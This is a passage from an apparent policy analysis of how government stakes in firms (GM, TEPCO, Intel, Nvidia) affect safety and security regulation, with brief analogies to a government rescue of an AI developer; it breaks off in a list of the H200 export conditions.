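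The administration had other, stronger motives. Obama wanted a million electric cars on American roads by 2015, and buyers of a Volt received a federal tax credit of $7,500. Mike Kelly, a Republican congressman and Chevrolet dealer, showed the subcommittee pictures of the president and several cabinet members with the Volt and called it a showpiece for the administration more than for GM. If he was right, NHTSA might have been equally slow to publicise a fire in the Nissan Leaf, an electric car whose maker the government did not own, because the administration wanted electric cars to succeed whoever made them.

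Jordan's other suspicion concerned fuel economy. Firehouse's *General Motors Head Defends Safety of Chevy Volt* reports that the committee's staff asked whether negotiations over stricter mileage standards had contributed to the delay. The dates fit, since Obama announced an agreement with carmakers on July 29, less than eight weeks after the fire. But the motive is doubtful. Strickland testified that the law forbids NHTSA to count on electric cars when it sets mileage standards. As Jordan's questions implied, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which was writing matching emissions rules, was under no such ban. German, however, said that carmakers could meet the proposed standards without selling any plug-in cars, so a scandal over the Volt would not have stopped the standards.

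Some critics of the rescue, however, argued that it gave officials leverage to win carmakers' support for stricter fuel-economy standards. If so, the government used a rescued firm's dependence to make it accept a cost for the benefit of outsiders, even though doing so could lower the value of the government's own shares.

The timing of the first agreement makes this somewhat plausible. Obama announced it in May 2009, less than two weeks before GM filed for bankruptcy, when the company was in a weak position to oppose the officials deciding whether to finance it. But Ford, Honda and Toyota, which the government did not own, also supported the new standards. Carmakers had a commercial reason to agree, because they preferred one national standard to separate federal and Californian ones. The rescue may have made GM and Chrysler agree sooner, or more quietly, to standards that the rest of the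 industry accepted anyway.

### The ignition switch

In several of GM's small cars from the 2000s, the ignition switch could slip out of the running position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM reported the defect to NHTSA on February 7, 2014, about two months after Treasury sold its last GM shares. By late March the recall covered about 2.1 million cars, according to Friedman.

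The sequence looked suspicious to opponents of the rescue. Peter Flaherty of the conservative National Legal and Policy Center urged a House committee to examine "what, if any influence" government ownership had had on the failure to deal with the cars, but he did not offer proof that it had any. Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* reports his letter and Attorney General Eric Holder's reply to a similar question. Holder said he was not sure that ownership had affected the response and declined to go further.

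Friedman told Congress that NHTSA had reviewed the available information several times and had not found enough evidence of a defect to open a formal investigation. He also said that GM had withheld "critical information". His agency's defects office had only 51 people, 16 of them investigators, to handle more than 45,000 complaints a year.

Congressional investigators later concluded that NHTSA had enough information to identify the defect as early as 2007. The agency considered a formal investigation that year but decided against it. The US government owned no GM shares at the time, so government ownership cannot have caused the original failure.

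Government ownership could still have prolonged NHTSA's failure to act. The agency considered the same cars again in 2010 and again did nothing, and by then the government was GM's largest shareholder and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Showing that ownership affected this second decision would require some sign that officials reasoned differently than they had the first time, such as stronger evidence that they dismissed or a warning about the share sale. But both times the agency's explanation was that the data did not show a trend. Since it made the same mistake for the same reason before and after the government bought its stake, the purchase probably did not cause the mistake.

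The Transportation Department's reviews in 2015 support this reading. They found that NHTSA's staff had not properly understood how the airbags worked and had not challenged the information GM gave them. The department's inspector general also criticised poor training and weak data analysis. These faults would have made NHTSA slow to find a complicated defect in any company's cars.

We can infer even less about the regulator from the date of the recall, because GM chose it. Carmakers have five business days to tell NHTSA once they determine that a safety defect exists, and NHTSA had no open investigation that might have forced a recall sooner. One could suspect GM of waiting, because it badly wanted Treasury to sell its remaining shares, and a recall of two million cars in the autumn of 2013 might have lowered the share price and delayed the final sale. But such a delay would reflect GM's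 wish to be free of its owner, and the evidence for it would have to come from GM's own records of who knew what and when.

The rescue also affected the victims because the bankruptcy plan that the government financed did not make the new GM responsible for complaints and lawsuits that predated the restructuring. Those claims stayed with the old company, which held only unwanted assets. In 2014 GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, at first declined to promise that the new company would accept liability for earlier deaths and injuries, though GM later set up a compensation fund.

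Treasury stood to recover more money if old claims stayed with the old company. It initially owned 60.8% of the new GM, so every $100 million of claims left behind was worth up to $60.8 million to it. Limiting old debts is a normal purpose of bankruptcy, and GM might not have survived otherwise. A government rescuing an AI developer would face the same decision about claims for harm from models released before the firm failed. Leaving those claims with the old firm would raise the value of the government's shares even if no one weakened a safety condition.

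### How to compare carmakers

A single case can't settle whether government ownership changed NHTSA's behaviour, because we can't observe how NHTSA would have treated a privately owned GM in 2011. Comparing the rescued companies, GM and Chrysler, with Ford, Honda and Toyota could provide better evidence. The comparison would test whether NHTSA's treatment of the two groups diverged when the government bought its shares and converged again when it sold them.

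A low recall count for GM could mean either that NHTSA was lenient or that GM was building better cars. Friedman's testimony makes a more useful distinction between recalls that carmakers begin on their own and "influenced" recalls that follow an NHTSA investigation. Over the ten years to 2014, carmakers recalled more than 83 million vehicles without an investigation and more than 86 million because of one. If NHTSA had been protecting GM, influenced recalls should have fallen at GM relative to other companies, and the wait between the first complaints and a formal investigation should have grown.

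Fines are a second measure of enforcement. Carmakers paid more than $85 million in fines between 2009 and early 2014 for reporting defects too late, which Friedman presented as proof of a tougher approach. But that total covers the whole industry, so it can't show whether the agency was equally tough on the company the government partly owned.

The Toyota affair would complicate any such study. It became public soon after the government acquired its GM shares, and both Toyota and NHTSA had reason to become more cautious. Toyota's recalls would then rise for reasons unrelated to the government's stake in GM, which would make NHTSA appear lenient towards GM. Ford would therefore be a better comparison than Toyota.

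### Public utilities and politically connected firms

The statistics are much better for organisations that governments own permanently. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private bodies that do the same work under the same American environmental laws. They used records from 2000 to 2011 for more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act, and from 2010 to 2013 for more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act. These figures come from Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

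In a policy brief, Teodoro and Konisky (2015) express the results as the difference between a public facility and a similar private one. The table combines figures from Government Executive (2015) and from a summary published by the LSE.

| Outcome | Public bodies compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals: out of compliance | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals: high-priority violations | 20% more likely |
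| Water utilities: health violations | 14% more |
| Water utilities: monitoring violations | 29% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals: punitive sanction after a violation | 1% less likely |
| Power plants and hospitals: fine after a violation | 20% less likely |
| Water utilities: formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely |

The percentages are relative, so if regulators fined 10 of every 100 private violators, they would fine 8 of every 100 public ones. Two of the three differences in punishment are too small to matter much in practice, so the evidence of leniency comes mostly from the fines. But regulators may have given public violators other penalties instead, since both groups were nearly equally likely to receive some punitive sanction.

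Public bodies broke the rules more often on every measure. The largest gap is in monitoring, which covers a utility's duty to test its water and report the results. An organisation that skips a test also hides whatever the test would have found. A requirement that an AI developer test its models is more like this duty than like a limit on pollution.

Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern through politics. A city that upgrades its water plant has to pay for the work, perhaps by raising voters' water bills. If the regulator objects, city officials can appeal to other politicians, which a private company usually finds harder. The regulator knows this, and knows that a fine would take money from a public budget rather than from shareholders. Enforcement against a public body is therefore politically harder and less effective.

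The study's evidence about utilities has limits. Cities did not acquire their utilities at random, and a public plant may be older or poorer than a private one in ways the records miss. Regulators may also inspect public plants less carefully, which would make the true difference in violations larger than the recorded one. Konisky himself warned against treating the results as a simple argument for privatisation, which can bring other problems, such as less accountability.

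In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found higher rates of worker deaths at Chinese companies whose senior managers had once held high government office. The link was weaker in provinces where officials' promotion depended on meeting safety targets, which suggests that officials protect favoured firms less when their own careers depend on safety. In the earlier formula, the promotion rules raised b, the weight on safety. The study examined political connections, not government shareholdings, so it provides no evidence on how repayment affects enforcement.

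### Permanent owners and temporary ones

A temporary stake in a listed company differs from a city's ownership of its waterworks, most obviously in who pays a fine. Suppose NHTSA had fined GM $100 million while Treasury held 26.5% of the company. The government would have collected $100 million, and its shares would have lost at most $26.5 million in value. Private shareholders would have borne the rest of the loss. When a government owns the whole firm, a fine only moves money from one government account to another. Regulators thus have less reason to be lenient with a firm like GM than with a public utility, so Konisky and Teodoro's figures may overstate how leniently a part-owned firm would be treated.

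GM's managers were also less able than a mayor to count on political allies. Much of Congress disliked the rescue, and members of the House committee spent a morning accusing NHTSA of protecting the company. Akerson rejected the suggestion that GM was getting a free ride. At least while a rescue is still controversial, its opponents watch for favours to the firm, whereas few people watch a town's water utility in this way.

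But a temporary owner is tempted to delay news of a hidden fault until after it sells, because the buyers then bear the loss. A permanent owner, such as a city that keeps its waterworks, gains little by delaying because it will pay for the fault sooner or later. If a defect would have taken two dollars off GM's share price, Treasury would have saved $400 million by keeping it quiet until it had sold 200 million shares.

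One way to test for this effect is to compare the dates of safety announcements with the dates of share sales. The Volt case does not fit the pattern, since the public learned of the fire in November 2011, 13 months before Treasury's next sale. The timing of the ignition switch case fits better, because regulators decided not to investigate in the year of the IPO and the recall came soon after Treasury sold its last shares. But regulators had also declined to investigate in 2007, when the government owned no shares in the company.

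A rescuer could reduce the temptation to withhold test failures by setting a deadline for publishing them. If a regulator had to publish every serious failure within, say, 30 days, officials could not hold one back until after a share sale, and they would not have to defend a five-month silence. Strickland would probably object that early reports frighten people about products that turn out to be safe, as happened to some extent with the Volt. The rule would matter most where the government can't say when it will sell, as with the Japanese state's long-held stake in the nuclear operator Tokyo Electric Power.

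## Tokyo Electric Power and the restart of its reactors

The Japanese state took control of Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) in 2012, a year after three reactors melted down at the company's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and it still held most of the company's voting rights in 2026. To recover its money, the state needs TEPCO to earn much more. The company mainly hoped to do so by restarting another nuclear plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Niigata Prefecture. A safety regulator with no part in the rescue kept that plant shut for years.

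The safety rules came from general law, so they applied to every nuclear operator, and TEPCO could not escape them by repaying the state.

### The rescue and the money to be recovered

The accident forced about 160,000 people from their homes and left TEPCO with compensation bills it could not pay. In February 2012 the industry minister, Yukio Edano, told the company's president that the state wanted voting rights in proportion to its investment, according to a transcript from the prime minister's office (Kantei, 2012). On July 31 a state-backed fund paid TEPCO one trillion yen (then $12.8 billion) for 50.11% of the voting rights. The fund could raise its holding to 75.84% if the company failed to reform (AFP, *TEPCO receives $12.8 billion public bailout*, 2012).

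The shares were the smaller part of the rescue. The government also issues bonds to the fund, which passes the money to TEPCO for compensation and clean-up. The government recovers the money over many years, mostly through payments by TEPCO and other power companies. The industry ministry's *東京電力の賠償費用等の見通しと交付国債の発行限度額の見直しについて* (METI, 2023) raised the ceiling on this support from 13.5 trillion to 15.4 trillion yen. Of the new total, 9.2 trillion was for compensation, 4 trillion for decontamination and 2.2 trillion for storing contaminated soil and waste. In 2012 the rescuers had expected compensation to cost about 2.5 trillion.

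The government planned to cover the 4 trillion yen for decontamination with the profit from selling its TEPCO shares. Adding the one trillion it paid for them, the sale has to bring in 5 trillion. If the state's part of the company's value matches its part of the votes, the whole company would have to be worth

5 trillion yen ÷ 0.5011 = 10 trillion yen,

or 6.6 trillion yen if the fund first raised its holding to 75.84%. In January 2026 TEPCO's ordinary shares traded at 705 yen and were worth about 1.1 trillion in all, according to Japan IR's *Regarding the Funding Provided* (2025), an investor-information page. That figure appears to leave out the fund's special shares. Even if those were worth as much again, the company had reached only a third of the lower target.

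The state has controlled TEPCO for longer than it intended. TEPCO's plan of January 2014 called public control "temporary" and required a decision by the end of fiscal 2016 on whether to end it. Under the plan that ministers approved in January 2026, the fund still holds more than half of the votes.

### What a running reactor is worth

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the largest nuclear plant in the world, has seven reactors, all of which were offline by March 2012. The rescue plan nevertheless assumed that they would restart gradually from April 2013. The chief cabinet secretary, Osamu Fujimura, confirmed this in another transcript from Kantei (2012) and added that TEPCO also thought a restart needed local understanding.

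TEPCO's *Comprehensive Special Business Plan (Outline)* (2012) committed the government to "thorough efforts to reassure local residents" about the safety of restarting the plant. In May 2012, four months before the new safety regulator opened, the government thus agreed to promote the restart.

TEPCO's *Application for the Amendment of the Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026) estimates that one operating reactor improves the company's annual result by about 100 billion yen. TEPCO must provide 500 billion yen a year for Fukushima: 200 billion for compensation and 300 billion for dismantling the wrecked plant. Two reactors would therefore cover two-fifths of that amount. TEPCO concedes in the plan that its finances would not be solid even after a restart. In 2025 it also recorded a loss of 903 billion yen, about nine years of earnings from one reactor, for the work needed before it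 can remove melted fuel.

In the earlier formula, s is the share of a loss that falls on the government's claim. A half-owner would lose 50 billion yen for each year a reactor stood idle. The Japanese state probably loses more, because it also asks TEPCO for as large a special contribution as the company can afford, and that amount rises with TEPCO's profits. The state is therefore partly a shareholder and partly like a lender to a weak firm, and s is high for such a lender.

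### Who could keep the plant shut

Before the accident, the industry ministry both promoted nuclear power and housed its safety regulator. In 2012 Japan moved safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) outside the ministry. The industry minister and the prime minister approve TEPCO's recovery plans, while the NRA decides whether the company's reactors may run. Japan left TEPCO's shares with a state fund, whereas the AIG trust had moved that company's shares away from the officials who regulated it.

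The NRA is not fully separate from the government, because the prime minister appoints its commissioners with parliament's consent. But the NRA has no money to recover from TEPCO, and it can stop a reactor.

Niigata Prefecture had a second, informal veto. Japanese power companies customarily seek the agreement of the local governor before they restart a reactor.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2013 | TEPCO applies to the NRA for approval of Units 6 and 7 |
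| 2017 | The NRA clears both units under the post-Fukushima rules |
| 2021 | The NRA bans operation because of failures in the plant's security |
| December 2023 | The NRA lifts the ban and returns the plant to normal inspections |
| April 2024 | TEPCO loads fuel into Unit 7 |
| June 2025 | TEPCO loads fuel into Unit 6 and decides to start it first |
| October 13, 2025 | Unit 7 passes its deadline for an anti-terrorism facility |
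| November and December 2025 | Niigata's governor, then its assembly, approve the restart |
| January 21, 2026 | Unit 6 restarts, but TEPCO soon halts it |
| By February 10 | Unit 6 restarts again |
| April 16 | Unit 6 begins commercial operation |
| September 11 | The NRA moves the anti-terrorism deadline for Unit 6 |
| November 26 | TEPCO announces a further delay to the anti-terrorism facilities |

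Unit 6 restarted almost 13 years after the date in the rescue plan.

### The years of refusal

The NRA took about four years to clear Units 6 and 7. Adnkronos' *(Update) Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs* reports that the NRA then banned TEPCO from operating Unit 6 after flaws emerged in the company's protection against terrorism. TEPCO had to reform its security before the NRA lifted the ban. The company says that it "fundamentally" strengthened physical protection, reassigned staff and brought in outside experts.

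Each year of the ban would have cost the company about 200 billion yen if both units had otherwise been ready to run. The actual cost was smaller, though nobody can say by how much, because the units were not ready. Nuclear Engineering International's *Kashiwazaki Kariwa 6 reboots after delay* attributes the lost years to unfinished safety upgrades as well as security breaches, and Niigata had not yet agreed to a restart. An office that wanted repayment could still have accepted TEPCO's promise to improve and let the company prepare for a restart in the meantime.

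By the time TEPCO started Unit 6, other companies had already restarted 14 reactors, even though TEPCO was the firm in which the state had most to recover. There are good technical and political reasons for the delay, including TEPCO's record at Fukushima. But if the state's stake had governed the regulator's decisions, one would expect TEPCO to have restarted earlier.

The restart in January 2026 also went badly. Jiji Press' *TEPCO to Start Commercial Operations of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Reactor* (2026) reports that an alarm failure during a test of the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction, delayed the start by a day. TEPCO then halted the reactor shortly after starting it. Two postponements delayed commercial operation by about 50 days, which cost roughly 14 billion yen at a rate of 100 billion yen a year. The company's managers accepted that cost, but they would have risked another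 ban if they had ignored a fault in the first week after the restart.

### The deadline that moved

Since 2013, Japanese rules have required each nuclear plant to build a backup facility for use if terrorists crash an aircraft into the plant or otherwise destroy much of its equipment. Operators can use the facility to lower the pressure in the reactor, pump in water and release gas through a filter, to keep the structure around the reactor from bursting. Unlike the pay limits at GM and AIG, this rule exists only to protect outsiders from a disaster.

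Operators originally had five years from the date the rules took effect to build the facility. In 2016 the NRA moved the start of that period to the date it approved each reactor's construction plan. In 2019 it refused a further extension and confirmed that reactors without the facility would have to shut down. In 2026 it moved the start again, to the final inspection before a reactor enters service.

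The change moved TEPCO's deadline for Unit 6 from September 2029 to April 2031, allowing about 19 more months of operation, worth about 160 billion yen. TEPCO may need even longer. In February 2025 it provisionally scheduled completion for September 2031, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発のテロ対策施設、工事工程を見直しへ コンクリートに不均一な仕上がり* (2026), a Japanese news report.

Moving a deadline weakens a condition without waiving it. Kyodo likewise reported in Malay Mail (2026) that the decision was "effectively seen as an easing of restrictions". The regulator received 152 public comments before it adopted the rule.

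The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, denied that this was "a simple extension". According to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, he argued that a rule companies cannot meet does not work as a rule, and that very few of the 12 reactors with finished facilities had met the five-year limit. Kyodo reported that only one had met the initial deadline. That is decent evidence that five years was too short. But companies also have less reason to hurry if they expect a deadline to move, and the record does not show whether they were late because construction was slow or because they expected more time. The regulator had already moved the deadline once, and JAIF's *NRA to Conduct Additional Hearings on Requests to Extend Deadlines* shows that operators had asked for another extension.

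TEPCO says that its reactors' other emergency equipment can prevent a severe accident for now without the missing facility. It has an interest in this view. If that equipment were enough for every attack, the regulator would not need to require the facility. Residents near Unit 6 will bear the remaining risk for up to five years of operation.

The state's wish to be repaid explains the change poorly. The reactor that needed the change most urgently was Tohoku Electric Power's Onagawa Unit 2, which would otherwise have had to shut in December 2026. The NRA also excluded the two reactors that had already missed their deadlines, including Unit 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. If the NRA had included Unit 7, TEPCO could have prepared the reactor for restart in September 2026 instead of waiting for the facility, then due in August 2029. Almost three more years of operation would have been worth up to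 290 billion yen, well above the gain at Unit 6. The NRA would probably have included Unit 7 if it had been trying to help the state recover its investment.

When reporters asked about the exclusion, Yamanaka said that the change was based on overall performance, not made for particular plants, and that the priority for plants already late was to finish construction. His answer does not fully explain why a late reactor needs the facility before it runs when a new one, which poses the same physical danger, may run for five years without it. The exclusion makes more sense as a penalty, because it preserves some reason for operators to meet the next deadline.

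Unit 7's restart will be delayed further. On November 26, 2026, TEPCO said it had to revise the schedule because the concrete in part of a main structure had set unevenly, but it did not say which unit's facility was affected. UA.News' *TEPCO delays reactor restart at world’s largest nuclear plant* reports that the company found the problem in September and that its contractor expects Unit 7 to be delayed by more than a year, which would cost TEPCO at least another 100 billion yen. As of late November, Unit 6 was running and Unit 7 was still shut.

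### Pressure through energy policy

Ministers could pursue a restart without asking the NRA to relax a safety rule for TEPCO, and the government had reasons to want nuclear power apart from its shareholding in TEPCO. In February 2025 it approved an energy plan that dropped an aim, in place since 2014, of minimising reliance on nuclear power. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026) attributes the shift to growing demand for electricity, partly from data centres. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was pushing for more restarts and that Japan faced a global oil crisis.

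Government policy did influence the regulator on how long reactors may run. In February 2023 the cabinet approved a plan to let reactors operate for longer. Days later, according to World Nuclear News' *NRA approves use of Japanese reactors beyond 60 years*, a majority of the NRA's commissioners voted for a new system of repeated ten-year extensions with no upper limit. They also approved a draft law to remove the old limit on operating periods, which would allow reactors to run past 60 years by not counting time spent offline.

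Unit 6 entered service in 1996 and stood idle for almost 14 years. If the government let TEPCO add ten of those years to the end of the reactor's life, the company estimates they would bring in a trillion yen, six times the gain from the later anti-terrorism deadline. But the money would arrive after 2056, so it adds little to TEPCO's share price today. The rule change also applied to every operator. Separating the regulator from the shareholder does not prevent the cabinet from shaping the rules that the regulator enforces, as it did here. Inspectors can still refuse an extension for a reactor in poor condition.

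An independent regulator also depends on what companies tell it. In January 2026, the month Unit 6 restarted, news broke that Chubu Electric Power had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. The NRA later announced that the company had tried to cover up evidence after an investigation began, and Chubu withdrew its application to restart two reactors. The state did not control Chubu, so the case is not evidence about repayment, but it makes TEPCO's assurances harder for residents to accept.

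### Winning Niigata's consent

The government put much of its effort into persuading Niigata. In a September 2025 survey, around 60% of the prefecture's residents opposed the restart and 37% supported it. Governor Hideyo Hanazumi approved the restart in November, and the prefectural assembly backed him in December.

As part of the case for approval, TEPCO's 2026 plan lists a financial contribution to the prefecture among its measures to win residents' understanding. The state, which rescued TEPCO, controls the company and ministers approve its plans, so the payment gave the state a way to support the restart it wanted through TEPCO. Such a payment can be fair compensation for living near a nuclear plant, but it does not make the plant safer.

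Jiji Press' *TEPCO Restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa No. 6 Reactor* reports that Niigata Prefecture agreed to the restart on condition that the central government improve safety further. The prefecture confirmed seven items with the government, including better evacuation roads and shelters. 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026) summarises the progress report that the prefecture received in November 2026. Work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters, but the government had not finished the road improvements at any of the 88 sites.

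The report does not prove that the government broke its word, because roads take longer than ten months to build. It does show the commitment problem discussed earlier for rescue contracts, except that here the government made the promise to a prefecture. Before December 2025, Niigata could withhold its consent until the work was done. Once the reactor was running, the government no longer needed that consent, and Niigata had little to bargain with beyond a threat to oppose Unit 7.

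Critics also object that Japan has nowhere to put the waste. Yamaguchi reports that Unit 6's used-fuel pool was 88% full and that the plant was one of three whose pools would fill within five years. Takeyuki Inagaki, who runs the plant, agreed that without a solid plan for the fuel, "our power generation will stall sooner or later."

The NRA could make TEPCO build the anti-terrorism facility because it could keep a reactor shut until the company finished. Niigata had the same kind of power until it consented to the restart, and it could have required the evacuation roads to be finished first.

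## US government deals with Intel and Nvidia since 2025

Niigata gave up its power over TEPCO's reactor before the government had finished the evacuation roads. In August 2025 the US Commerce Department also gave up conditions early, releasing the chipmaker Intel from most of the terms of a grant, but it received almost a tenth of the company in return. The same month, the Trump administration agreed to license some chip exports to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue Nvidia and its competitor AMD earned from them.

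The deals are relevant because the US government gained a financial interest in each company at about the time it changed terms that protected security or the public. Neither deal was a rescue, since Intel was struggling but not bankrupt and Nvidia was one of the most profitable companies in the world.

### What Intel gave and received

The CHIPS Act of 2022 offered companies grants for building chip factories in the United States. In November 2024, the Commerce Department agreed to pay Intel up to $7.865 billion for projects in Arizona, Oregon, New Mexico and Ohio. It had paid about $2.2 billion of that by August 2025. Intel was also due about $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make advanced chips for the US military.

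On August 22, 2025, Intel and the government agreed to turn the unpaid grants into a share purchase. The government would get 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of Intel, for $8.9 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025). Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a securities filing, divides the purchase into two parts. Commerce would pay $5.7 billion of the factory money early and receive 274.6 million shares at $20.74 each. The other 158.7 million shares went into escrow, and Commerce would receive them at $20 each as it made the Secure Enclave payments. Both prices were below the market price.

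The government added no new money, so Intel gave it a stake of nearly 10% for payments Intel had already been promised. In return, Intel got the money earlier and was freed from most of the conditions. The filing also describes the shares as compensation for Commerce's "willingness to permit" the payments, which suggests that Intel could not otherwise count on receiving them.

The government's stake in Intel is passive and, according to Intel's press release, carries no board seat or right to information. The Commerce Department must vote its shares as the board recommends unless the law requires otherwise. It may vote as it likes on anything that would breach the share agreement, make Intel less able to meet its obligations under that agreement, or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. If other shareholders proposed stricter security at Intel's factories and the board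 objected, the department would normally have to vote against the proposal.

### The grant terms that ended

On August 27, Intel and the Commerce Department signed an amendment to the 2024 grant agreement. A second filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing of the deal, contains the amendment's full text. In the table below, a "clawback" is a right to take the grant money back.

| Term of the 2024 grant | What it mainly protected | After August 27, 2025 |
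|---|---|---|
| Share of profits above a threshold | Public money | Ended |
| Construction milestones before each payment | Public money, the factories | Ended |
| Clawback if a project is late | Public money, the factories | Kept, with "completion" redefined |
| Regular reporting, audits and inspections | Public money, compliance | Ended |
| Workforce policies | Workers | Ended unless required by law |
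| Promises to obey export-control, sanctions and environmental laws | Security, the public | Ended as grant terms; the laws still apply |
| Limits on selling the manufacturing business | Domestic production | Mostly ended |
| Ban on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Security | Kept, but its duration is unclear |
| Ban on expanding advanced chipmaking in countries such as China | Security | Kept |
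| Ban on using grant money for dividends or share buybacks | Public money | Kept |

The profit share was purely financial. Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) gave the government a percentage of the cash that the Arizona, Ohio and New Mexico projects earned above a threshold, up to 75% of what it had paid for each. If Commerce had paid those grants in full, it could have received at most 75% of $5.94 billion, or $4.46 billion. The government exchanged this right for Intel stock, which has no such ceiling but can lose value, so its return remained uncertain.

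The amendment kept the clawback for late projects but left it with little practical effect. Under the 2024 agreement, a project was complete when Intel had met its construction milestones to Commerce's satisfaction. Under the amendment, every project counts as complete once Intel has spent a combined $7.865 billion on them, and Intel certified that it had already spent at least that much. The new factory in Ohio, still years from opening, therefore appears to count as complete.

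The new definition also affects a security term in the 2024 agreement, which barred Intel from joint research or licensing of sensitive technology with a "foreign entity of concern", such as a company controlled by the Chinese state. The ban was to last until five years after completion, but the amendment ended it at completion. On a literal reading, the ban had already expired when the amendment took effect.

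Commerce may have lost a security term because a document it signed five days after the share agreement changed a definition. Neither side seems to have intended this. Intel's filing lists the ban among the requirements that continue, and federal rules may set the ban's length separately.

Most of the other security terms that ended had repeated existing law, so Intel still has to obey export controls and sanctions. But a violation no longer puts the grant at risk, and Commerce has lost its contractual right to send auditors into the factories. Cyber-security is a partial exception, because the 2024 agreement required Intel to have reasonable plans for protecting its systems and sensitive information from attack. The amendment released the remaining money without requiring Intel to confirm again that it had such plans. The loss is probably small, since a chipmaker has its own reasons to guard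 its designs.

Most of the terms that clearly ended had protected public money, workers and domestic production. None resembled a requirement to test a dangerous product before its release. The main terms that remained were requirements that Congress had written into the CHIPS Act. Similarly, the pay limits set by law at GM outlasted the terms that Treasury waived in 2012.

### When enforcement pays the owner

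Commerce partly replaced one of the lost terms, a limit on how much of its foundry business Intel could sell, with a financial claim. The foundry makes chips, including for other companies, and the government wants it to keep reliable owners. Under the 2024 terms, if the foundry became a separate private company, Intel had to keep at least 50.1% of it unless Commerce approved a larger sale (Tech Monitor, 2024). If the foundry went public, Intel could not sell more than 35% to any one shareholder unless Intel remained the largest shareholder.

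Commerce instead received a warrant for 240.5 million more Intel shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's holding in the foundry falls below 51% before late August 2030. If Intel's shares were trading at $30 then, the warrant would be worth $2.4 billion. Having to issue so many shares at a discount may discourage Intel from selling that much of the foundry. But if the share price is above $20, the government could also profit from the sale that the old rule restricted.

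Other terms give Commerce a financial reason to be strict. If Intel broke the ban on expanding in China, Commerce could demand the whole grant back. It would recover up to $7.865 billion, while the repayment would reduce the value of its 9.9% stake by about $0.78 billion. But the agreement also lets the commerce secretary waive the recovery and negotiate a "mitigation agreement" instead, so the department that holds the shares can soften the condition.

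The escrow creates a similar incentive. If Intel never receives the Secure Enclave payments, for whatever reason, Commerce gets half of the escrowed shares without paying for them and the rest are cancelled. Commerce would keep $3.17 billion and gain 79.4 million shares, worth $1.59 billion at $20 each. It therefore has no financial reason to overlook a failure to meet that programme's conditions.

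A rescuer could use the same device for a safety condition, by requiring the firm to hand over extra shares each time it skips a test. The penalty would fall on the other shareholders and leave the firm's cash untouched, which matters when the firm is weak. But the government would gain from each breach, so officials might be slow to prevent one. Intel's risk disclosures include a related problem. The Secure Enclave money depends partly on Congress, so Intel could lose the shares without doing anything wrong.

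### Charging for permission to export

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 to limit their use in frontier AI and by the Chinese military. Nvidia responded by designing a less powerful chip, the H20, for Chinese customers. Reporter.gr's *Η Nvidia χάνει έδαφος στην Κίνα* describes how new rules stopped those sales too in April 2025.

In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips in China in exchange for export licences. Lowenkron and Sasso (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, attribute this to a person familiar with the deal. President Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had talked him down to 15%. Fortune (2025) also quotes him as calling the H20 "obsolete".

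Critics objected that the 15% payment did nothing to reduce the security risk. "You either have a national security problem or you don't," Deborah Elms of the Hinrich Foundation, a trade research group, said in City AM's *Nvidia and AMD to pay US 15 per cent cut*. This is too strict, because a government may accept a moderate security risk for a large enough benefit. But she was right that paying the Treasury does not make it harder for the Chinese military to obtain H20 chips, so there was no security reason to charge for exporting them.

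The payment also gave the government a reason to want more sales. HotHardware's *NVIDIA, AMD To Pay 15% Of Chinese H20 And MI308 AI Chip* cites an estimate that Nvidia would have sold China about $23 billion worth of H20 chips without the ban. The government's 15% share of that revenue would have been $3.45 billion. If profit were half of revenue, a 10% share of the profit, as with a stake like the one in Intel, would have been $1.15 billion, about a third as much.

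However, Washington already had a financial interest in these exports. On the same profit, the 21% corporate tax would have raised about $2.4 billion, which the administration gave up when it stopped the sales in April. Officials probably notice a payment the president negotiated in person more than general tax revenue. Even so, the April decision shows that the prospect of money was not enough to keep the exports going.

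The order of events also counts against the charge that the administration lifted the restriction for the money. It had signalled in late July, as part of a trade truce with China, that it would license the H20, and the payment came afterwards. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Fortune (2025) that the payment was an add-on and an "opportunity to raise government revenue". The money may still have mattered once the talks began, since the president was unlikely to refuse the licence on security grounds after asking for 20% and settling for 15%.

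The arrangement had a weak legal basis because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. An official confirmed the terms to the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Dayton Daily News, but spoke anonymously because the administration had not formally announced the policy. No published figure shows that the government collected anything under it.

### The H200 terms

Analysts who spoke to Fortune in August 2025 saw the payment as a one-off. Four months later, Trump said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States.

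The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security turned this into a published rule in January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse such exports, and now it would consider each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- exports must not reduce the supply available to American customers;
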